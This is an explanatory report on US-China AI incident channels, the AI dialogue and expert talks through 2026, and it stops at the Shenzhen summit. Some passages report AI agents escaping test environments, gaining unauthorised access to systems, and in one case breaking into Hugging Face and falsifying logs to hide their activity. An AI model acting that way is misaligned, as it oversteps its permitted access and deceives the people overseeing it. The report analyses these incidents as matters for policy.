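# US-China communication channels on AI threats and incidents, and what they can achieve

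## What are these channels for?

An AI incident channel is a standing line of contact through which one government tells another about a serious event involving artificial intelligence. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open one and to hold regular talks, called the AI dialogue, on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both countries' texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI, because President Donald Trump dislikes the older term, but the texts are otherwise nearly the same on these two points.

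Suppose a hospital network in Chengdu goes down. Doctors lose access to patient records, and ambulances have to go to other hospitals. The network's engineers trace the attack to an AI agent running in a data centre in Virginia. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, for instance by visiting websites, writing code and logging in to other computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that the US and Chinese governments would probably concentrate on events that do serious physical or economic harm. He gave a similar example, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

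Beijing now needs to know whether a criminal used the agent to attack the hospital, perhaps for ransom, whether an American company lost control of an experiment, or whether the US government ordered an attack.

The three explanations look much alike from Chengdu. Engineers there know which machines the agent entered, what code it left behind, and when. To tell the explanations apart, they would need to know who rented the server, what instructions the agent had, and whether its operators were trying to switch it off, and most of that evidence is in Virginia. So China, which most needs the answer, lacks the evidence, and the United States may not yet know that there is anything to look for.

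Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that a government which distrusts the other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and may retaliate for an accident. If Beijing instead mistakes a real attack for a malfunction, it leaves other hospitals vulnerable.

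### Three functions

If a criminal was behind the attack, the channel would be used to share information about malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that use AI to do deliberate harm. Beijing would send the addresses from which the attack came, the times, samples of the code and whatever it knows about the people involved. It would also ask Washington to keep the server's logs, close the account and find the customer. Washington would send back what the logs contain and the names of any other targets on the agent's list. Washington would want Beijing's message because American hospitals may be next, and because suspicion falls on the US government until somebody finds the culprit.

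Xiao sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. That seems right for a group that threatens both countries, but less clearly so for a gang that robs only foreigners and is somewhat tolerated at home.

Closing an account does not always help, either. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download, run and change. A criminal can use a downloaded copy without an account, and the developer can neither monitor the misuse nor take the model back. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by four months on average. At that rate, an ability that a company guards behind its own controls in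 January is available without them by about May. Knowing who is misusing the ability then becomes more valuable, because the developer's controls are less effective at preventing misuse.

An accident calls for a different message, which Washington would ideally send before anyone in Chengdu asks. The American developer notices that an agent has escaped its test environment and tells its own government, which warns Beijing. The warning covers which system escaped, when it got out, which networks it has reached, what traces to look for, how to block it, and whether the operators have stopped it. An hour's notice might be enough for the hospital to disconnect its records.

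Beijing would clearly want such a warning. Washington has a less obvious reason to send it, because it would have to admit a failure and reveal something about an American system to a rival. The argument for sending it is that the hospital will eventually find the traffic, and an explanation is easier to believe if it arrives before the discovery.

The most serious accident of this kind is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot quickly stop it. The sender then has to issue a warning while still knowing very little.

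People who follow the talks already disagree about how bad an event must be before it deserves a warning. Paul Triolo, who works on Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Agents built with OpenAI's models have already gained such access elsewhere, for instance to an Australian government health data portal. A break-in that harms nobody would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Xiao would set the threshold lower still and have each side tell the other about vulnerabilities, even if nobody has exploited them yet.

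That leaves the possibility that the US government ordered the attack. Washington would use the channel to clarify its intentions, saying that it gave no such order and that no further attacks are coming, and explaining what it is doing to stop the agent. Beijing would want to hear this because it may have only hours to decide whether to strike back, and it gains nothing from a fight over a malfunction.

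A government that had ordered an attack would also deny it, so a denial alone gives the other side no reason to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI hotline a step in the right direction. But he wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. To believe a denial from Washington, Beijing would need other evidence, such as logs it can check for itself.

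Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, instead gave VOA two categories of incident: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. Her second category combines criminals and hostile states. The difference between them matters for a channel, because the two governments can be on the same side against a criminal, though it matters less to an engineer repairing the damage. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, listed the aims of the talks in November 2026 as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and alerting each other to serious incidents. These aims cover both intentions and accidents, but they cover criminal attacks only when those count as serious incidents.

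The three functions also need different people. Police and cyber-defence officers can act on an address and an account name. A warning about a runaway agent needs engineers in both countries, and Triolo expects that governments would have to assign technical staff to the job. If an incident touched nuclear command and control, or infrastructure of similar importance, Sisson said, word should reach the two leaders quickly. Xiao describes an underlying "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Xiao suggests starting small, with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. On the morning after the Chengdu failure, Beijing does not know whether it is dealing with a thief, a bug or an act of state, so it does not know whom to call. Unlike a line between leaders, a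 contact point that takes every report and passes it on would let Beijing report the failure before it knows the cause.

### Why the United States and China

The United States and China lead in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent that can bring down a hospital network without human help, by design or by mistake, is therefore more likely to come from one of them than from anywhere else.

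The United States is months ahead of China in AI capabilities. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of roughly three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

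Those figures all predate Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had placed above Opus 4.8, the flagship model of the American developer Anthropic until June, in the text ranking run by Arena, a site that compares models. That result is better evidence that the lead has shrunk than that it has been erased, since Anthropic had by then released a stronger model. DW, the German broadcaster, described China after K3 as just a few months behind, which is probably as precise as an estimate for late 2026 should be. Whether the gap is shrinking at all is disputed. CFR thought in the spring that it might be widening, because American firms use AI to develop their next models faster.

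Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. This figure measures a gap in performance rather than time, so it doesn't contradict a lag of several months.

The exact length of China's lag hardly matters for the incident channel, because both countries have systems that could cause a serious incident whether the lag is four months or eight. It matters more for the politics. Chan told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more pessimistic, arguing that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

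### What each arrangement obliges a government to do

People call the September channel a hotline, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the comparison with the Cold War "red telephone". A hotline only obliges a government to keep the line open and staff it with someone who answers and can pass messages upwards. The government doesn't have to call or tell the truth. After the Chengdu failure, Beijing could call and Washington could reply that it was looking into the matter, and both would have kept their commitments.

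A scheduled dialogue requires both sides to send officials who know the subject to meet on an agreed date. The American and Chinese militaries already have one for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reported that at their November 2026 meeting they reviewed how their rules of behaviour had been applied over the year and settled the topics for 2027. Scheduled talks on AI would be useful before an incident, when each side can learn how the other tests its models and the two can agree on what counts as an incident. They wouldn't help during an emergency such as a hospital outage. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

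A notification duty requires a government to tell the other side about any event above an agreed level of seriousness, the notification threshold, whether or not it wants to. Under such a duty, Washington would have had to warn Beijing once it knew that the stray agent had reached the hospital.

Notifying each other of incidents takes more preparation than setting up a phone line. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on the threshold. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Berkowitz found in September that both the kinds of incident and the kinds of notice were unclear.

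An arms-control agreement obliges a government to limit its capabilities or how it uses them by not building, keeping or deploying certain systems, and usually gives the other side some way to check. It is the only one of the four arrangements that restricts AI itself. The other three are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misjudgement without limiting capabilities. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

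As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed on a dialogue and a channel, but neither appears to have announced that the channel is working. Bessent said that the two leaders reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding appears in no written statement. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

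## What talks on AI took place before 2026, and what did they produce?

Before 2026, American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts outside government met far more often, but they could not make commitments on behalf of their governments.

### From Woodside to Geneva

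The official talks grew out of a November 2023 summit in Woodside, south of San Francisco. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed there that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies. In April 2024, Wang and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed to hold a first formal meeting, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

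The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a Chinese summary translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). Yang brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

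The Americans wanted to discuss technical risks, especially those of the most advanced systems. A senior official said beforehand that Washington sought an exchange of views rather than any particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Officials also said that American policies were not up for negotiation. Beijing's agenda was broader. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published the day before the meeting, listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room to discuss export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China.

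Each government published its own summary afterwards, and there was no joint statement. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). The Chinese protested against US "restrictions and repression" and asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks.

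Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Washington had not asked for an agreement, so the Americans' disappointment was presumably with the conversation itself. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, noted that both countries had sent mid-level officials and set low expectations.

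### Why Geneva went badly

One explanation is that the two governments sent the wrong people to talk to each other. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, blamed poor preparation. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and said each side had come with its own expectations of the agenda.

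The list of delegates only partly supports this. Beijing sent officials from the bodies that regulate AI and fund research, as well as diplomats. But it put the foreign ministry's America department in charge, although the ministry's arms control department normally negotiates on global AI governance. The former international lawyer who writes Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, much like climate talks. If so, the mismatch resulted from what Beijing wanted, and other delegates with the same instructions would have raised the same complaint.

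Better preparation might have lowered the Americans' expectations, but it could hardly have made the meeting a success, because the Chinese delegates wanted relief from export controls and the United States had already ruled that out. Singer notes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" trade, which would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he thinks it should reject such a trade again.

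Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, puts more weight on Chinese suspicion. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Washington was asking to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI while withholding the chips China needed to build it, so a safety rule for advanced systems could easily look like another way to keep China behind.

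Sullivan also gave a simpler reason, which doesn't involve suspicion. He thinks Chinese officials found the idea of losing control of an AI system rather abstract because China was concentrating on practical applications, while American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI. He pointed out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain of too little computing power, and some say they may never catch up. In his view, China is behind in the race to AGI because it lacks the resources, whatever its officials say about their priorities.

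A Chinese commentary published in Geopolitechs at the time was less gloomy about the Geneva meeting. It called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", said this was expected, and counted it a success that the two countries had sat down calmly at all. At other meetings that year, American experts had kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, but most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead on safety, because its companies had to follow binding rules on watermarks, training data and safety evaluation. The United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that might not outlast the coming election.

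That last doubt was justified, since Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The commentary also said the world still needed concrete research to prove that the catastrophic risks existed, which fits Sullivan's account of why Chinese officials found them abstract.

Export controls therefore explain more of the failure of the Geneva talks than the choice of delegates does. They explain Beijing's choice of lead department, the protest in its summary and what the attendees remember. But the "trap" theory can't fully explain the failure either, because Beijing accepted an American proposal about a limit on AI later that year.

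### The statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included a similar statement, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Earlier that year, the two countries had co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly.

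The agreement's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times described it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The agreement still allows AI to help detect a launch, sort intelligence or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). The wording also doesn't specify how much the human has to do, so a commander who approves a machine's recommendation with no time to question it would arguably still comply.

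Sullivan recalled in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that even this agreement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a Chinese signature would expose a difference with Moscow. When a reporter in Lima asked why China had changed its mind after refusing to sign a similar text from Seoul, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

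If the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, the negotiation began by about the time of Woodside, months before the Geneva meeting. Geneva may have helped it along. Some writers go further and treat the statement as a result of Geneva, as the newsletter AI Safety in China does in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The two leaders set up no way to check that either country was complying. The American readout mentions no inspections, no exchange of information about launch procedures and no date for a review. Sullivan later explained that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything an algorithm can do. A government could take the human out of a launch procedure by changing software, and nobody outside would see any difference.

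Sullivan told reporters in Lima that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the two countries needed some basic principle to build on. This seems a fair description of the statement's value. It didn't require Beijing to give up any chips, computing power or secrets, which probably made it easier to accept than the agenda the Americans had brought to Geneva.

### Why the talks lapsed in 2025

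The two governments had agreed to hold a second round of talks after Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Biden's term ended before they held one. Sullivan was asked in Lima whether the incoming administration had given any assurance that it would continue the work, and he answered, "No, obviously not."

He says that he urged Trump's team to pick up the dialogue, and that they didn't seem particularly interested. Trump's new executive order instead made American dominance in AI the goal, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse the technology's development. In April, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) found that the administration had still not said whether it would continue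 the talks. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, a US national laboratory that does nuclear-weapons research.

The two countries' AI negotiations turned instead to chips and computing power. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times the reasoning was that if the race has only one winner, the United States should speed up rather than talk. After meeting in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, Trump and Xi said they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, but no official talks on its risks followed that year.

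This evidence suggests the talks lapsed mainly because Washington lost interest. Much of it comes from Sullivan, who has his own record to defend, but Geopolitechs also describes Washington as lukewarm. On the Chinese side, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly called in January 2026 for official talks to resume, four months before the two presidents agreed to restart them.

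### The Brookings-Tsinghua exchange

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between experts outside government Track 2. Track 2 experts often include former officials, who know how their governments think but no longer speak for them.

The exchange between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian works, began in October 2019, before any of the official talks. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Their teams of technology and security experts met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). During the pandemic they met online.

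Early on, the teams found that without shared definitions they couldn't be sure what the other side meant, one of the organisers recalled at a public event (Brookings, 2025). So the Americans wrote one glossary of AI terms and the Chinese wrote another, and the two institutions published both in August 2024. The parallel glossaries let each side see what the other means by a term, even where their definitions differ.

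This would help an incident channel. If a Chinese official reports that a company has "lost control" of an agent, the American taking the call needs to know whether the agent ignored an instruction or the staff could not shut it down. The parallel format also suits Chinese sensitivities. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone.

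Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* credits the exchange with an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. The two presidents endorsed the same principle in Lima, but they may not have got it from the experts, since the State Department was already pressing China and Russia on the point before Geneva. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the exchange, said on the Brookings podcast that governments keep "total deniability" about what such talks produce. That makes it easier for participants to explore ideas, but it makes the talks' influence nearly impossible to trace.

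Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* goes further and says unofficial dialogues helped prepare the Geneva meeting. It also says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which matches neither government's summary, so its account of the meeting's origins deserves some caution.

In February 2026 the exchange turned to malicious actors. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), a collection of essays, argued that the two countries should work together against people who use AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation, and proposed shared safety guidelines and crisis communication channels. Three months later Bessent said the official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The essays may have influenced that aim, but by then both governments had a more pressing reason to worry about Mythos,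 a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. In June the Tsinghua team published its own essays, and soon afterwards Edelman and Xiao jointly presented the exchange's work at a UN conference in Geneva.

### Scientists and safety institutes

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The group's website lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each ended with a public statement.

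In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines for AI development that would prohibit, among other things, systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement, published in the magazine Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. It also called on experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and emergency plans.

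Neither government appears to have adopted the red lines. Incident reporting has come closer to official policy, because the two governments agreed on their channel two years after the Venice meeting. But that channel connects only the two governments, while the scientists had in mind an international body that would coordinate many countries' safety authorities.

Safety institutes have mostly been in contact through wider gatherings. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research at a 2025 conference in Singapore. A new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July 2026. It is a research agenda that binds no government, and it covers how to evaluate AI systems, assess the risk of losing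 control of them and run such tests securely.

Direct cooperation between an American and a Chinese institute is harder, because neither country has put one institution in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that CAISI is one of at least nine bodies working in the field in Washington, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models. China has a network of technical institutions called CnAISDA, but no evaluator with clear authority over frontier models. An American tester who wanted to compare results would have trouble finding a Chinese counterpart.

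Scientists can still reach similar findings separately. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's, according to Singer. This is some evidence that the Chinese scepticism of 2024 has weakened, at least among researchers.

Former officials and experts from both countries also met in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. The talks covered semiconductors and produced a written text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In April 2026, a team from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing. The institute's *Ahead of Beijing* concluded that there was a basis for structured talks.

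Some of these contacts have drawn criticism. In spring 2026 two Chinese experts spoke by video at a Capitol Hill panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, saw the appearance as part of a Chinese campaign to set the world's AI rules. This concern applies more to public panels than to closed meetings, which have no public audience to persuade.

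Closed meetings are also becoming harder to arrange. Xiao wrote in August 2026 that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She says they need to be able to take part without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputation, and recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### What unofficial talks can and cannot do

Edelman said that people in government don't have time to sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outside experts to do it. Karman Lucero argued in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* in 2024 that politics would tightly constrain the official dialogue and that experts could achieve much more.

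Glossaries are one product of that time. Xiao has also proposed scenario exercises, which the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. Suppose an American and a Chinese team both work through the Chengdu hospital attack. They receive the same facts in stages: first the outage, then the address in Virginia, then a message from Washington. At each stage, both teams write down what they think has happened and what their government would do. If the Americans think their message is reassuring and the Chinese read it as stalling, the two sides have found a fault in the wording before anyone needs to use it. Officials could then borrow the improved wording without having committed to anything during the exercise.

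In a real attack, an American professor who has known the Tsinghua team for years could explain by phone what a piece of the agent's code probably does. But the professor couldn't make the data centre's operator hand over its logs or promise that the attack would stop, and wouldn't know whether the US government had ordered it. Sullivan, who wants Track 2 talks to continue, wrote that there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments.

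## What have the two governments agreed in 2026?

In 2026 the two governments made two written commitments on AI: to hold the AI dialogue and to open an incident channel. American officials have since described wider understandings on testing AI models and keeping humans involved in military decisions. China's published accounts of the meetings include neither.

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

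In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. About a month later, the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in AI talks with China in 2025, agreed to start them.

Mythos probably helped change Washington's attitude because it made the danger easy to picture. At Geneva the Americans had worried about AI escaping human control, which the Chinese delegates had considered an academic concern. A gang using a model to break into banks is a more familiar problem. Washington couldn't solve it by supervising American companies alone, because a Chinese company might publish an open-weight model with similar abilities within months, and only Beijing could stop that company.

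At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. This is the best evidence that Mythos mattered, because an administration worried mainly about runaway AI or nuclear weapons would probably have chosen another aim. But Trump also had a diplomatic reason to agree, since leaders who meet often need things to announce, and talks on AI are easy to promise. He and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, which Bessent later called historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

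China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the talks would go ahead. The word "protocol" suggests a written procedure, but neither government appears to have published one. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the summit's result only as an agreement to launch talks between the governments on AI governance.

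The US government remained worried about hacking after the summit. In July the Washington Examiner reported that the administration had recently pressed Anthropic to shut off worldwide access to Mythos 5, a later version, and to another model, Fable 5, because of a hacking incident linked to China. The administration was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as K3. It was therefore preparing to work with Beijing against malicious users while also regarding China as one source of the threat.

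### Bessent's proposal in New York

The same July report, which drew on Reuters, said the two governments would hold their first AI talks under Trump in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Four sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead the American side. Triolo expected the meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Putting the Treasury in charge moved AI into the trade talks, away from the diplomats and security officials who had led in 2024. Bessent was already negotiating tariffs with his counterpart, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Both men had far more authority than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models or investigates cyberattacks, and a tariff dispute could now delay talks on runaway AI agents.

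The Americans' concerns also seem to have widened over the summer. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. No criminal or terrorist had obtained the models, so a protocol against non-state actors would not have prevented the break-in or warned anybody about it.

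An alert system would suit that kind of event better, and Bessent proposed one on 20 September. He met the Chinese delegation at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. He presented this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported earlier that month that the Americans would also ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

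Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded chip export controls, which had caused friction at the Geneva talks. The Chinese delegates stayed anyway, perhaps because they also had tariffs to discuss. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had AI in its headline but was otherwise a report on economic and trade consultations. Stanciuc noted that Beijing had not yet answered the American proposal, and that the two sides had agreed to meet again on AI but had not set a date, place or format.

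### The texts of 25 and 26 September

Beijing responded within a week. Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and on the last evening the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council posted its own list of results the next day, which Xinhua also published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items.

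In both texts, the purpose of the AI dialogue is to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. Neither requires the governments to reach a conclusion or to tell the public what they discussed.

The American and Chinese texts differ on the date of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". The American wording would also allow October and, on a strict reading, would require the exchange to happen before November begins. The difference may just be loose drafting, since The Korea Times thought that even the American phrase pointed to the Shenzhen summit. But this is the only deadline for the AI commitments in either text, so the public has no other deadline to hold the governments to.

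The two texts describe the incident channel in nearly identical words. Both record an agreement to establish one, but neither sets a date, names an office to run it, or obliges anybody to use it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Bessent's proposal in New York set a rough threshold, since the event had to be a matter of national security, but neither text includes that condition. The negotiators may have failed to agree on it or left it for technical staff to work out.

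The two AI passages also leave out Bessent's original aim, with no mention of criminals, terrorists or other non-state actors. Xi did raise the subject when he met Trump on 24 September. ChinaTechNews reported that he proposed the two countries guard together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Officials can discuss this in the dialogue, because the word "risks" is broad enough to cover it. It is less clear that police could use the incident channel to pass on a suspected hacker's name.

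The Chinese text also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If Beijing suspected the US military of an AI attack, a military channel might be more suitable than one set up by finance and trade officials. Neither text explains how the two channels would relate to each other.

The two governments disagree about whether they agreed on a name for AI. According to the White House, both leaders would use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quoted the Chinese foreign ministry as replying, without adopting the term, that China "respects the US side's wording". Beijing's published texts still use "artificial intelligence". The name hardly matters, but Trump's account went further than Beijing's on something both leaders had discussed in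 person, which is a reason for caution about later American accounts that Beijing has not confirmed.

Opinions differ on how much the September commitments are worth. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could stop disputes from escalating. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. The White House has also limited its ambitions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

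### What Bessent added on 10 November

Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Besides the channel for alerts, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

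The exchange of testing practices was new, since neither September text mentions testing. In a modest exchange, CAISI might explain how it checks whether a model can find flaws in banking software, and a Chinese institute might explain its own method, without either side handing over a model or a list of the flaws it found. Bessent said only that he expected an exchange to happen, and the Chinese texts of September and November contain no matching promise, so it is safer to treat the exchange as an American plan.

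His description of the alerts raises a problem that did not arise under the vague wording of the September texts. Newsroom America, which summarised the text released by the Treasury, wrote that either nation could alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". In the Chengdu example, an American agent running in Virginia attacks a Chinese hospital, so Washington should clearly send the alert. But if the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese open-weight model, each government could reasonably expect the other to send the alert, because the model would be Chinese and the server American.

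The wording also covers only the government that sends a warning. After the hospital failure, Beijing would mostly want to ask questions, and Bessent described no duty to answer them. He told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

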